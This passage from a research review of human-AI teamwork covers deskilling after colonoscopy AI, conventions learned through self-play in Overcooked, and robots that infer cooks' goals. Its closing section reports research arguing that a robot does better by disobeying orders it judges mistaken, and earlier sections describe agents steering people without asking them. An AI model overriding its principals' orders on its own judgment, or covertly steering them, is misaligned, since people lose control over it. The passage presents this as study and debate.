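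The Lego experiment fits this explanation but doesn't establish it. People who planned the work themselves could think about the jobs while planning and then had three minutes to study the schedule, while people whose robot did the planning had only the three minutes. Some of the difference may therefore come from the extra time rather than from making the choices. An experiment could separate the two by giving both groups the same total time, perhaps by having one group copy out the robot's schedule.

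In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber gave 30 people varying amounts of automation in a simulated control task and sometimes made it fail. Having the computer carry out decisions helped while the automation worked, but people performed much worse when it failed. Yet people were more aware of the situation when the computer made the decisions, which is the opposite of what the mechanism predicts.

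One possible explanation is that people running a simulation can use the attention they save to watch it. People can't easily watch two teammates while building a Lego kit, so they depend much more on remembering the plan. If so, a robot that takes over decisions would harm awareness most when the person is busy with their own work. The robot might help by showing what everyone is doing.

Gombolay and colleagues recommend letting the robot plan if people will rarely have to step in or if a poor response would do little harm. The times from 2015 give a rough break-even point. Letting the robot assign all the jobs saves 122 seconds per run compared with shared planning. If the robot fails in one run out of 20, that saving disappears when a person who has lost track needs an extra 122 × 20 = 2,440 seconds, or about 40 minutes, to sort out each failure. If it fails in every second run, an extra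 four minutes per failure is enough to cancel the saving.

Nobody knows how long the recovery would take, because the robot never failed and the experiment ended with the questionnaire. The researchers asked who would do the remaining jobs if the robot were no longer available, but they report no scores for that question. It comes closest to covering what a person would need to know. Time is also the wrong measure where a failure could injure someone. Gombolay and colleagues note that loss of awareness with highly automated systems has contributed to hundreds of deaths in aviation.

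### Finding fewer growths without the AI

Someone who has lost track of a task may catch up within minutes. Skill fades more slowly, and a questionnaire given during the task won't detect the loss. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence that doctors perform worse without AI after getting used to working with it.

The study is about colonoscopy, in which a doctor moves a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI analyzes the video and draws a box around anything suspicious. Each box is an explicit suggestion about where to look, though the AI doesn't plan how to influence the doctor the way the steering robots plan how to influence people.

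*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before four Polish centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors who performed them had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After introducing the AI, the centres decided at random which patients would be examined with it, so doctors weren't choosing the easier cases to do without it.

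Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 percent. Afterwards, when working without it, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients, or 22.4 percent. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those 648 patients. The uncertainty is large, with a 95 percent confidence interval for the drop of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. After the researchers adjusted for differences such as patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been before the AI was introduced.

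The main problem is that the two groups of patients came at different times, which the random assignment doesn't solve. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists seasonal variation, changes in the kinds of patients and other trends as possible explanations, and notes that the study covered only a few months in one country. Budzyń and Romańczyk wrote in The Hospitalist that the drop appeared at several centres and among most of the doctors, which makes a problem at a single clinic a less likely explanation. They also said the drop was larger at centres that had started with higher detection rates. That could mean better doctors had more skill to lose, but chance would produce the same pattern, since a centre that has had an unusually good three months will probably do less well in the next three.

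Even if the AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre suggested that doctors may put less effort into their own decisions once they have AI. A doctor who expects a box to appear may search less thoroughly, and may keep this habit when examining patients without the AI. The result for those patients is the same either way, but a change in effort should be much easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

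### What happened when the AI was taken away

A Norwegian trial helps distinguish the two. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more. Unlike the Polish measure, this doesn't depend on laboratory tests to confirm what the growth was.

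| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Once it was gone, neither group was significantly better or worse than before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the drop in Poland may have been temporary, since those doctors were still using the AI with other patients. They also mention an eye-tracking study that found people move their eyes less when a detection system is running, so doctors may just need to get back into the habit of looking around.

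For experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times the odds before, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish figure of 0.69 lies outside that range. Although the two studies measured different things, this is reasonable evidence against a lasting loss as large as the Polish drop, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. The Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it. If they largely ignored it, they had little chance to become dependent on it.

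The result for inexperienced doctors is harder to interpret. They appear to have kept more than half of their improvement, but most of the apparent gain arises because the doctors with higher detection rates performed many more of the colonoscopies in the last phase, while three of the seven performed only 14, 17 and 25. A model that accounts for this puts the odds of detection at 1.03 times the original level, which is practically no change. These doctors had also gained well over a year of experience between the first phase and the last, which should have made them better. The AI may therefore have held back some learning without making anyone worse than when they started.

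Other studies suggest that people can keep or even gain skill. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' detection rates without AI did not fall after their hospital introduced it. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster, though three years of practice could also explain this. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (2025), Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues looked back at the independent work of six doctors and found better results among those who had trained with AI. With so few doctors, one or two talented trainees could account for the difference.

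### Learning when to trust the machine

A person can also learn when the machine is likely to be wrong. A 2024 review covered 74 studies of people working with AI on tasks such as classifying images, predicting house prices and writing code. On average, the pair did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. This is a much harder test than comparing the pair with the person alone, because the pair will fail it if the person overrules a good machine too often.

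Julian Berger, Stefan Herzog and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development reanalysed those studies in 2026. According to *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, 2026), participants were told the right answer after each decision in only 10 of the 74 studies. In the other 64, they had to decide how far to trust the AI without finding out how often it was right.

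In studies where the AI explained its advice and people got feedback on outcomes, the pair tended to do better than either partner alone. In studies with explanations but no feedback, the pair did distinctly worse than the better partner alone. Feedback without explanations made no clear difference. A plausible reason is that an explanation can make wrong advice sound convincing, and people need to see some outcomes before they can tell good explanations from bad ones.

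None of the 74 studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the pattern may come from other differences between the studies. The tasks with feedback may have been easier to learn, for example. With only ten such studies, one or two unusual ones could also have a large effect on the pattern. The results are a good reason to run an experiment that makes this comparison, but they don't show that feedback would rescue a team that is doing badly.

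They also don't show that people became more skilled at the task. Someone who learns that an AI is unreliable with blurry images will make better joint decisions but may be no better at reading blurry images alone. For the Polish doctors, the AI might have improved what they found together while their own searching got worse. Researchers can't distinguish these cases using only the team's score.

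### Testing people after the agent has gone

To detect lost awareness, researchers could stop a steering experiment without warning and ask participants about what they would need to know to take over. They could then remove the agent and measure how long each person takes to get the team working again. They should do this only once with each person, as Gombolay and colleagues did, because people who expect questions will prepare for them.

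Measuring skill takes at least two tests of the person working without the agent, one before they meet it and one afterwards. It also takes a comparison group that practises for just as long without the agent. The effect on skill is then

(after − before, with the agent) − (after − before, without it).

Suppose everyone starts at 50 points. People who practise with the agent reach 60 on their own, while the comparison group reaches 70. The agent's effect is 10 − 20 = −10 points. Everyone improved, but the agent halved how much its partners learned. Without the comparison group, the experiment would look like a success. The Norwegian trial had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the AI slowed down the inexperienced doctors.

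The timing of the later test matters too. Testing people alone during a period when they otherwise work with the agent would detect the kind of drop that Budzyń and colleagues found. Testing them again some weeks after the agent has gone would show whether the drop lasts. If performance recovers quickly, people had probably just relaxed their effort.

Small changes are hard to detect. Pedersen and colleagues calculated that they needed 688 colonoscopies in each phase for an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 30 to 35 percent. Most steering experiments have no more than a few dozen participants. They can get more information from each trial by recording a score instead of just success or failure, but they would still easily miss a modest loss.

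The cooking game in which Hong and colleagues' agent blocked the way to the onions would suit such a test. After playing with that agent, each player could cook with a partner who never blocks anything. Players who worked out that tomatoes are worth more should keep using them, but those who were only walking around an obstacle will probably go back to onions, and their team will lose what the agent had gained for it. Ideally, players would do this with several new partners, since some of what they learned may work only with the original agent.

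## Habits learned with one agent that fail with other partners

Someone who learns from a steering agent in *Overcooked* that tomatoes are worth more can use that knowledge with any partner. But they may also learn that this agent always walks clockwise, or that a plate on the left counter means the soup is ready. These are conventions, and a new partner may follow different ones. An agent can therefore raise a team's score while teaching the person habits that hinder them with other partners.

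### Keeping left in a corridor

Two people walk towards each other down a narrow corridor ten times. They pass if both keep to their own left or both keep to their own right; otherwise, they block each other. Each pass earns the pair 10 points, and each block earns nothing. One pair has settled on keeping left, but then one of them leaves and the replacement expects to keep right.

| Who meets in the corridor | Score over ten passes |
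|---|---|
| The original pair, both keeping left | 100 |
| Left-keeper and new partner, neither ever switches | 0 |
| Left-keeper and new partner, the left-keeper switches after four blocks | 60 |
| Left-keeper and new partner, the left-keeper switches after one block | 90 |
| Left-keeper and new partner, both switch after every block | 0 |
| Beginner with no habit and new partner, the beginner switches after one block | 95 (average) |

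The left-keeper walks as well as before, but with a partner who keeps right, even a flexible left-keeper does slightly worse than a beginner, who starts on the correct side half the time. Since neither side is better, a robot that had steered the original pair from right to left would not have improved their score and would have left them with a habit that loses them points later. People also bring their own conventions. Some of those who refused to step aside for the robot HERB in the hallway said that people should walk on the right.

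### Separating the task from the partner

Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, designed an agent that stores what the task requires separately from what it has settled on with each partner. It has one neural network for the task, which it uses with everyone, and another for each partner. Both networks give a probability for every action, and the agent's final probability is proportional to

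task network's probability × partner network's probability.

In the corridor, the task network might give 0.5 to left, 0.5 to right and 0 to walking straight on. If the network for the old partner gives 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the products are 0.4, 0.05 and 0, so after rescaling the agent goes left 89 percent of the time. For a new partner, the agent starts with a fresh partner network that gives all three actions equal weight. It then chooses left and right equally often, still never walks straight on, and only has to learn which side to take.

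Many pairs of networks could produce the same final probabilities, so the agent might store a partner's habit in the task network by mistake. To discourage this, training adds a penalty,

sum over all actions of |task network's probability − average final probability across partners|.

If half the training partners keep left and half keep right, the average is 0.5 for each side. A task network that gave 0.8 to left and 0.2 to right would receive a penalty of 0.6.

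This works only if the training partners differ. If they all kept left, the average for left would be 1, and the agent would treat keeping left as a requirement of the task. A person who has worked with only one agent has the same problem, because they can't tell from experience which of their habits another partner would share.

Shih and colleagues tested their agents on three tasks. In one, two players use a red block and a blue block to rebuild a pattern that only the player with the red block can see. The task requires that player to put the red block in the correct place. The player must also use the red block's position to hint at where the blue one goes, and that takes a convention. The agents with the penalty generally adapted to new partners fastest. All these partners were programs, although the researchers based one set on real people's choices.

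### What 23 pairs carried over

Those choices came from an experiment in which 23 pairs of people, sitting in separate rooms, played a matching game. In each of three situations, both players picked one of four options and scored a point if they picked the same good one. They saw each other's choices afterwards but couldn't communicate in any other way. After five tries, the same pairs played a second game in which some of the good options had changed. Counting the pairs that scored on their first try gives:

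| Situation | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| A: one good option, which then moved | 22 of 23 | 21 of 23 |
| B: two good options, then two different ones | 9 of 23 | 11 of 23 |
| C: two good options, which stayed the same | 13 of 23 | 22 of 23 |

When two options were good and the pair had no history with them, people matched about half the time, as they would by chance. In situation C, 22 pairs had agreed on an option by the end of the first game, and in 21 of those pairs both players picked it again at the start of the second. General practice can't explain this, because the same people improved little in situation B. In situation A, both players in one pair stuck with the option that had been correct in the first game, but it no longer worked and they scored nothing.

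This is good evidence that people carry conventions from one task to the next, at least over a few minutes and in a very simple game. But nobody in the experiment changed partners or played with a machine. It shows how useful a convention is while a pair stays together, but not how much it hurts their performance with new partners.

### Agents trained with copies of themselves

Many game-playing agents learn by self-play, practising with copies of themselves. This has produced agents that beat expert players at games such as Go. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, argued that cooperative games are different because a partner's mistake hurts both players. In their competitive example, an agent that expects 3 points gets 7 when its opponent makes a mistake, while in the cooperative version, an agent that expects 8 points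 gets 1 when its partner does.

Copies of an agent also share all its arbitrary habits. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that learned Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints about their cards. The agents came to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the other player's newest card was playable, which no human partner would immediately understand.

To test the argument, the researchers had 60 people play *Overcooked* in five kitchens, each with one of three agents. One agent had trained by self-play, another in a small group of agents, and the third by playing with a model that imitated recorded human players. The third agent scored higher with people than the other two in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the remaining two. Overall, its advantage over each of the others was statistically significant. The researchers had left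 out games in which people did nothing or deliberately got in the agent's way. With those games included, the advantage over the self-play agent was no longer significant (*p* = 0.06).

One kitchen is a ring, so it has the same problem as the corridor. Players can go round either way as long as both choose the same direction. The self-play agents had usually learned only one direction, and they kept colliding with people until the people gave way. In another kitchen, the agents kept taking one route to the serving counter even when someone was standing in it, and people learned to stay out of the way.

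These agents changed how people played without planning to, because they never adapted. Carroll and colleagues suspect that this is why self-play agents did less badly with real people than with simulated ones, which couldn't learn to get out of the way. People's scores improved, but part of what they had learned was where one particular agent usually walked.

### Training with strangers

One remedy is to train the agent with more varied partners. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) first trained 32 agents separately by self-play, so that they would settle on different conventions. They kept three versions of each agent, one untrained, one half-trained and one fully trained, and then trained a new agent to play well with all of them. When 114 people played *Overcooked* with this agent and several others, they delivered significantly more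 soups with it and preferred it as a partner. With a simulated human partner, the new agent delivered 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 when it had practised only with the fully trained versions.

The practice partners never learned from the new agent, so it had to do all the adapting. That makes it easy to work with, but *ConventionPlay* argues that this kind of training produces agents that follow a partner's convention even when it is a poor one.

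Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026), in *NestRL*, tried to keep the ability to lead. In their version of *Overcooked*, each team has to agree on one of three recipes without talking. They trained their agent in stages:

- They wrote simple agents that each always made the same recipe.
- They trained a second set of agents with these. The second set learned to wait, see which recipe their partner was making, and follow.
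- They trained the final agent with the ones that waited, so it learned to choose first.

In simulation, the final agent committed to a recipe before its partner in about 80 percent of games. When it led, the partner made the same recipe 84 percent of the time. Each stage trains against partners that have stopped learning, so the two sides can't develop private signals together. For comparison, pairs of agents that learned at the same time succeeded in every game with their own partner but in only 19 percent of games with agents from other training runs. Many failed even with agents that had settled on the same recipe, so they must have had other incompatible habits.

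Twenty-five people then played with the *NestRL* agent and with the strongest earlier method. They completed the dish in 80 percent of games with the new agent and 52 percent with the other. They felt less rushed with the new agent and rated it as more adaptive. Their success rate with it rose over the five games of a round. Biswas and colleagues attribute this rise to the agent adapting to the person, but people were also getting used to the agent. The agent's lead was also easy to accept because all three recipes were equally good.

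Another recent method adjusts to the partner's skill and preferred way of coordinating. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) reports that the method earned 22 to 47 percent more with people than an earlier method did.

Language models seem to have a similar difficulty, although they don't learn to talk by self-play. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), 109 people played 50 rounds of a communication game with either another person or GPT-5, without being told which. Pairs of people formed conventions, and so did pairs of GPT-5 copies, but mixed pairs did not.

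### People and robots that adapt to each other

All these methods change the machine, but two experiments from Delft University of Technology and its partners looked more closely at how people change. In *Identifying Interaction Patterns of Tangible Co-Adaptations in Human-Robot Team Behaviors*, Van Zoelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2021) had 18 people cross a field while holding a robot on a leash. Each pair started with 60 points, lost one every second, and gained 10 for each hidden virtual object they found. Only the robot had the objects' locations, and only the person could judge the way to the finish. An experimenter steered the robot by remote control according to fixed rules. The robot followed the person when they pulled the leash tight and headed for an object when they let it hang loose.

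Over four rounds, some people led throughout, while others began by leading and gradually let the robot take over. Almost everyone had a different combination of how they used the leash, where they walked and which way they moved, yet people generally felt that the collaboration became more fluent. The robot followed the same rules with everyone, so many different arrangements can feel workable with a single partner. They may not have worked equally well, since people who gave up the lead over time seemed to score higher than those who always led, but there were only six people in each group.

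The robot in the second experiment was learning as well. *Becoming Team Members* (Van Zoelen, van den Bosch and Neerincx, 2021) used a computer simulation in which a person and a robot dig out an earthquake victim. The person can move only small rocks but can foresee which ones will fall. The robot can lift or break large rocks, and it learns by trial and error which of three ways of working gets the best results.

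Of the 21 people whose behaviour the researchers classified, eight never adapted to the robot, six learned to alternate between working and waiting for it to act, and seven found they could get it to lift or break a large rock by waiting on top of the rock. With these seven, the robot also came to choose lifting and breaking large rocks earlier than it did with the others, so the person's adaptation seems to have shaped the robot's. The researchers didn't test this difference statistically.

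After five runs, the scene changed to one with a rock that nobody could lift, and the old strategies often failed. People's ratings of how fluently the team worked fell, then appeared to recover over the next two runs. The partner stayed the same throughout. A new partner would have posed a different problem, because only this robot recognizes waiting on a rock as a signal, and a human rescuer might not understand why their teammate had stopped.

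Van Zoelen and colleagues use the term co-adaptation for when both partners change their behaviour as they work together, often without noticing. The researchers don't expect these changes to last in new situations unless the partners also talk about what they have learned. Talking would also help when someone switches partners, because people can more easily explain or drop a habit they know they have.

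### Is timing a convention too?

Partners may also get used to each other's pace. *Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task*, a 2026 Carnegie Mellon University study by Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez, varied the speed of a self-play agent in *Overcooked* without changing its policy. In the first experiment, with 91 people, the agent acted on every frame. In the second, with 85 different people, it paused between actions for as long as human players typically do.

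Roessling and colleagues conclude that matching the agent's pace to people's didn't improve the team's overall performance. Even with the slow agent, mixed teams did significantly worse than two people together. The researchers also divided the mixed teams' score by that of the better of two comparison groups, teams of two people and teams of two agents. This ratio rose from 0.13 with the fast agent to 0.75 with the slow one, but slowing the agent also slowed the teams of two agents, which had been the better comparison group in the first experiment. If pairs of fast agents delivered 40 soups and pairs of people delivered 8, for instance, the mixed teams would have gone only from about 5 soups to 6.

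The division of work changed more clearly. People did more of every job with the fast agent, while the slow agent concentrated more on putting onions in the pot and people did more of the plating. Pace therefore affects how partners divide the work, even when the agent would choose the same action in any given situation.

That doesn't make timing a convention, because several speeds would have to work about equally well, and no person can act on every frame. The pair would also have to settle on one of those speeds, whereas here the researchers set the agent's speed. But timing was a habit for the agent, much like always walking clockwise, because it had only practised with a partner as fast as itself. To test whether people form such habits, researchers could have them practise with a brisk or an unhurried partner, both within the normal human range, and then swap the partners. Heidersberger,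 Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *Partner familiarity enhances performance in a manual precision task*, found that people do better at precise manual work with a familiar human partner, and learning each other's timing could be one reason.

### Changing the partner after practice

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains people with an agent on a shared task and then measures how well they coordinate with someone else. *Human-inspired strategies for controlling swarm systems* describes part of such an experiment, a virtual reality herding game in which beginners did about as well with an artificial partner as with a human expert. The next step would be to test how well those beginners then herd with another beginner.

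The closest result is about language. In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (2024), people worked with an AI and later talked to each other without it. They were 16 percent more likely to use words they had heard from the AI than comparison words, even after the researchers removed remarks that mentioned the AI. So people can keep habits they picked up from an agent after they stop working with it. But using a borrowed word is harmless if the listener knows it, and the finding doesn't show whether coordination habits learned from an AI would help or hurt with other partners.

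The missing experiment could use the ring-shaped kitchen. Half the participants would practise with an agent that goes clockwise and half with an equally good one that goes anticlockwise. For the last game, half of each group would swap agents. Everyone would have had the same amount of practice, so any gap between those who swapped and those who stayed would come from the direction they had got used to. If beginners scored 50, people who stayed scored 90 and people who swapped scored 60, then 30 of the 40 points gained through practice would depend on the partner's direction.

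A final game with a human partner would show how much this matters in practice, since two people may agree on the direction within seconds. A further study could adapt the design of *From partners to populations* (2021), in which 92 people named unfamiliar shapes, playing sixteen trials with one human partner before moving on to the next. The paper's model predicts that people partly start afresh with each new partner but become more willing to carry expectations over as they meet more partners. If that holds for shared tasks, people who practise with several agents that follow different conventions should cope better with strangers, though they would probably score lower at first than people who practise with only one.

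## A cooking robot that finds out what its partner wants

Most of the steering agents described so far start with a fixed definition of good play. In the *Overcooked* tasks with a secret bonus for tomato soup, the researchers knew that people who went for the onions did not know about the bonus. A robot in a real kitchen couldn't tell from someone's actions alone whether they were mistaken about what the soups are worth or simply wanted onion soup. Steering them toward tomato soup would help if they were mistaken, but would work against them if they wanted onion soup.

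The robot in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* steers people into situations where their next action will show what they are cooking, without trying to change what they cook.

### Where a salad and a stew part ways

A person making a salad and a person making a stew both begin by fetching tomatoes, onions and kale, so the robot learns very little about the recipe by watching them do this. Once everything is on the counter, the person has to put the kale into either the bowl or the pan, which shows the robot which dish they are making. The researchers call such a situation a critical decision point.

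To find these points, the robot predicts what the person would do next under each possible goal and adds up the differences:

disagreement = sum over all pairs of goals of *D*(next action under one goal, next action under the other).

*D* measures how far two sets of probabilities differ. One option for *D* is the total variation distance, which is 0 if the predictions are identical and 1 if they have no action in common. Suppose a salad cook would put the kale in the bowl with probability 0.9 and in the pan with 0.1, while a stew cook would do the reverse. The disagreement is then 0.8, whereas it is 0 if both would fetch tomatoes next. A situation counts as a critical decision point if the disagreement exceeds a threshold the designers choose.

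There are many ways to make a salad, so the robot stores a set of action sequences for each recipe and averages over them. Two cooks who fetch the same ingredients in a different order don't create disagreement unless the order is also evidence about the recipe.

After each action, the robot updates its beliefs much as the table-carrying robot did, but it multiplies its belief in each goal by the probability of the action under that goal. If salad and stew start equally likely and the person puts the kale in the bowl, the products are 0.45 and 0.05, so the robot becomes 90 percent sure the goal is salad. If the person fetches tomatoes instead, its belief in salad stays at 50 percent.

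### Using up the uninformative jobs

The robot and the person take turns, and the robot plans four actions ahead. At each step it considers only the five most likely actions, which gives up to 625 possible sequences. It carries out the first action of the best sequence, watches how the person responds, and plans again.

The planner favours general actions, which would be useful for many recipes, so that the robot does little harm if its guess about the goal is wrong. It also favours possible futures that would change its belief about the goal. With 30 recipes, calculating the exact probability of each would take too long, so a neural network trained on 300,000 sample sequences estimates it. The network identified the correct recipe for 84 percent of sequences outside its training data.

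The robot's general actions also steer the person. Nobody can repeat an action or skip a turn, so when the robot fetches the water and the spoon, the person has fewer jobs left that fit every recipe and eventually has to do something specific to a recipe. This influence is gentle because it changes the order of the person's actions but not the meal. It depends heavily on the rules of the game, since in an ordinary kitchen the person could wait instead.

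### Results with simulated cooks and with one researcher

In simulation, the robot worked with scripted cooks who followed the recipes correctly. A meal took 18.7 steps on average if neither partner wasted any. The researchers counted the extra steps and compared their robot with three others:

| Robot | Average extra steps |
|---|---|
| Steers towards critical decision points | 0.70 |
| Seeks as much information as possible | 7.02 |
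| Looks for critical decision points but ignores past actions | 9.46 |
| Updates its belief and helps with the likeliest recipe (Bayesian Delegation) | 11.0 |

The steering robot usually made its first correct guess in the first third of the meal and its last wrong guess around the middle. The information-seeking robot used a method from the research on the car that nudged towards drivers to see whether they were paying attention. In the kitchen, it tended to commit to specific actions too early. Bayesian Delegation was designed for partners who act at the same time, so the researchers had to adapt it for turn-taking, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

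Both parts of the planner contributed. A robot that looked only for general actions predicted the recipe well but wasted steps, because it avoided the specific jobs the meal needed. One that looked only for changes in its belief wasted fewer steps but predicted poorly.

The evidence from real cooking is much more limited. The researchers ran two case studies with a robot arm, in which one of the researchers acted as the human partner and announced each action aloud so that the robot didn't have to recognise it on camera. For a kale and tomato smoothie, the steering robot took one extra step, while the others took seven to ten. For a nut and chocolate parfait, it took three extra steps because it fetched berries for a similar recipe, while the others took eight to ten. These trials show that the system runs on a real robot, but not how people who don't know the method would respond, or whether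 they would mind the robot taking the easy jobs.

The researchers also used the method in a game of hide-and-seek between two wheeled robots, one driven by a researcher. The seeker let the hider see it, which made the hider swerve towards a decision point. It then moved out of sight and watched which way the hider went. The seeker caught the hider in 27 steps on average, compared with 51 for a seeker that just tried to get closer and 66 for one that explored at random.

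### When the cook changes their mind

The robot assumes that people never make mistakes and never change goals. The same Yale team relaxed both assumptions in an earlier system, described in *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025). Simulated cooks started one of the 30 recipes and switched to another partway through, which gives 870 possible pairs. Some of these cooks also made a mistake at each step with probability 0.1.

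This robot keeps several lists of past actions that might still be relevant. If none of the lists fits any recipe, it infers that the person has switched recipes. It then looks for a set of earlier actions that could belong to the new meal, dropping the most specialised ones first. When cooks switched recipes, it settled on the correct one sooner than a robot that only watched, whether or not the cooks made mistakes. In the one demonstration with a real robot, a researcher began a berry smoothie and then put yogurt in a glass instead of the blender. The robot soon inferred that the goal had changed to a parfait.

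Ghose and colleagues show that a robot can recover from a partner's mistakes, but their robot cannot conclude that the partner is mistaken. It treats any action that fits nothing on its lists as a sign of a new goal, so if it met the onion-picker, it would look for a recipe with onions.

### Why more watching doesn't settle it

It might seem that a robot could solve the onion problem by watching for longer. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this is not enough. They describe a person by two things, a reward, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which is how the person turns wants into actions:

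behaviour = planner(reward).

The robot sees only the behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward, there is some planner that connects the two. The proof is short, since one can always choose a planner that produces this behaviour whatever the person wants. Here are four explanations of a cook who always picks onions:

| What the cook wants | How the cook chooses |
|---|---|
| The highest score | Sensibly, but without knowing about the tomato bonus |
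| Onion soup | Sensibly |
| Nothing in particular | Always takes onions |
| Anything but onion soup | Always does the worst thing for their own goal |

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the robot already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't rule any of these out.

The paper's surprising result is that preferring the simplest explanation that fits doesn't rule out the last two explanations, silly as they are. If simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward, they are among the simplest. A program that already contains the behaviour needs only a few more symbols to specify that the person wants nothing, or wants exactly what they do. Reversing both the goal and the way of pursuing it also adds almost nothing to the program's length, so simplicity can't distinguish a goal from its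 opposite.

A believable account of a real person has to specify which mistakes they make, when, and how badly, and that takes a much longer program. The paper argues for this last step but doesn't prove it. The argument rests partly on how much people disagree about what is rational, and on the failure of past attempts to find a simple rule.

People often reach similar conclusions about each other's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people must share "normative assumptions", which they did not get from observation alone. A robot needs some too. The usual one is that people choose better options more often and that their errors are random. In one common version, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its value. If someone values tomatoes one point more than onions, they pick onions 27 percent of the time when choosing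 between the two.

This assumption works for slips, but not for the cook who hasn't heard about the bonus. It implies that someone who preferred tomatoes would pick onions ten times in a row only about twice in a million tries. So the robot will become almost certain that the cook prefers onions, when the cook just doesn't know about the bonus. An alternative is to list particular kinds of error, such as short-sighted planning or a false belief, and estimate them together with the person's goals.

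With such a list, critical decision points become useful again. Suppose the cook either wants onion soup, or wants points and believes all soups are worth the same. If the onions are nearer, either kind of cook would take them. If the robot moves the tomatoes next to the pot, a cook who wants points should take the tomatoes to save time, while one who wants onion soup should still walk to the onions. But a cook who takes onions out of habit would also walk to them, so the robot could draw the wrong conclusion if its list leaves out habit.

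### What a question is worth

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 70 percent chance that its partner is mistaken and a 30 percent chance that they want onion soup. Steering gains 2 points if they are mistaken and loses 5 if they are not. On average it earns

0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.1,

so the robot should leave the person alone, although they are probably mistaken. Now suppose that a question costs 0.2 points and settles the matter. The robot steers only if the answer shows a mistake, and earns

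0.7 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.2.

The robot can also find out what the person wants by moving the tomatoes nearby. Suppose a mistaken cook then takes them 90 percent of the time and an onion-lover takes them 10 percent of the time, and the robot steers only if the person takes them.

| What the robot does | Partner is mistaken (70%) | Partner wants onion soup (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves them alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
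| Steers without checking | 2 | −5 | −0.1 |
| Asks first | 1.8 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Moves the tomatoes first, at no cost | 1.8 | −0.5 | 1.11 |

Asking is better even if moving the tomatoes carries no penalty, because a robot that asks never steers someone who wants onion soup. If moving them carried no penalty and the answers were correct only 90 percent of the time, asking would score 0.91 and moving the tomatoes would be better.

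If the answer is reliable, asking is the best choice whenever the chance of a mistake is between 10 and 96 percent. The range is wide because the downside of asking is small compared with what the robot could gain or lose. In this example, the best question may be "Did you know that tomato soups earn double?" The answer reveals whether the cook was mistaken, and the question itself supplies the missing information, so a cook who wants points needs no further steering. Asking still relies on the normative assumption that people understand the question and answer honestly.

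The Yale team has also built a robot that decides when to ask. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, give it a vague request such as "I want a quick Italian dinner" and let it watch the person cook. It asks a question if

uncertainty about the goal / log(number of plausible goals) > cost of interrupting.

The left side runs from 0, when the robot is certain, to 1, when every goal is equally likely. The cost is highest just after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum, which keeps the robot from asking too often. To choose a question, the robot estimates how much the possible answers would reduce its uncertainty. For instance, asking whether the dish should be warm or chilled separates oatmeal from a parfait. In tests mostly with simulated partners, the robot made significantly fewer mistakes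 than versions that relied on only words or only actions.

This rule depends on how uncertain the robot is but not on how bad an error would be. With probabilities of 70 and 30 percent, the left side is 0.88 whether a wrong guess loses 5 points or 0.05. This hardly matters when choosing between red and white sauce, but a robot that is about to override someone should also account for how much that person could lose.

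### The case for disobedience, and its weak point

When a person gives a direct order, it may seem safest for the robot to follow it. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, compare a robot that always obeys with one that treats each order as evidence about what the person wants. The second robot then does whatever looks best given all the orders so far. The researchers measure

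autonomy advantage = average reward from the robot's choice − average reward from obeying.

If the robot's model of the person is correct, the best robot of this kind provably never does worse on average than the obedient one, and it does better if the person sometimes gives poor orders. Suppose someone who likes tea asks for it on nine mornings and presses the coffee button by accident on the tenth. The obedient robot brings coffee, but the other robot can use the first nine orders to recognise the mistake.

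In the long run, the advantage is larger with people who make more errors, although the robot takes longer to learn what they want. The robot can gain this advantage only by sometimes disobeying. Eventually, it follows an order only when the order is the best choice.

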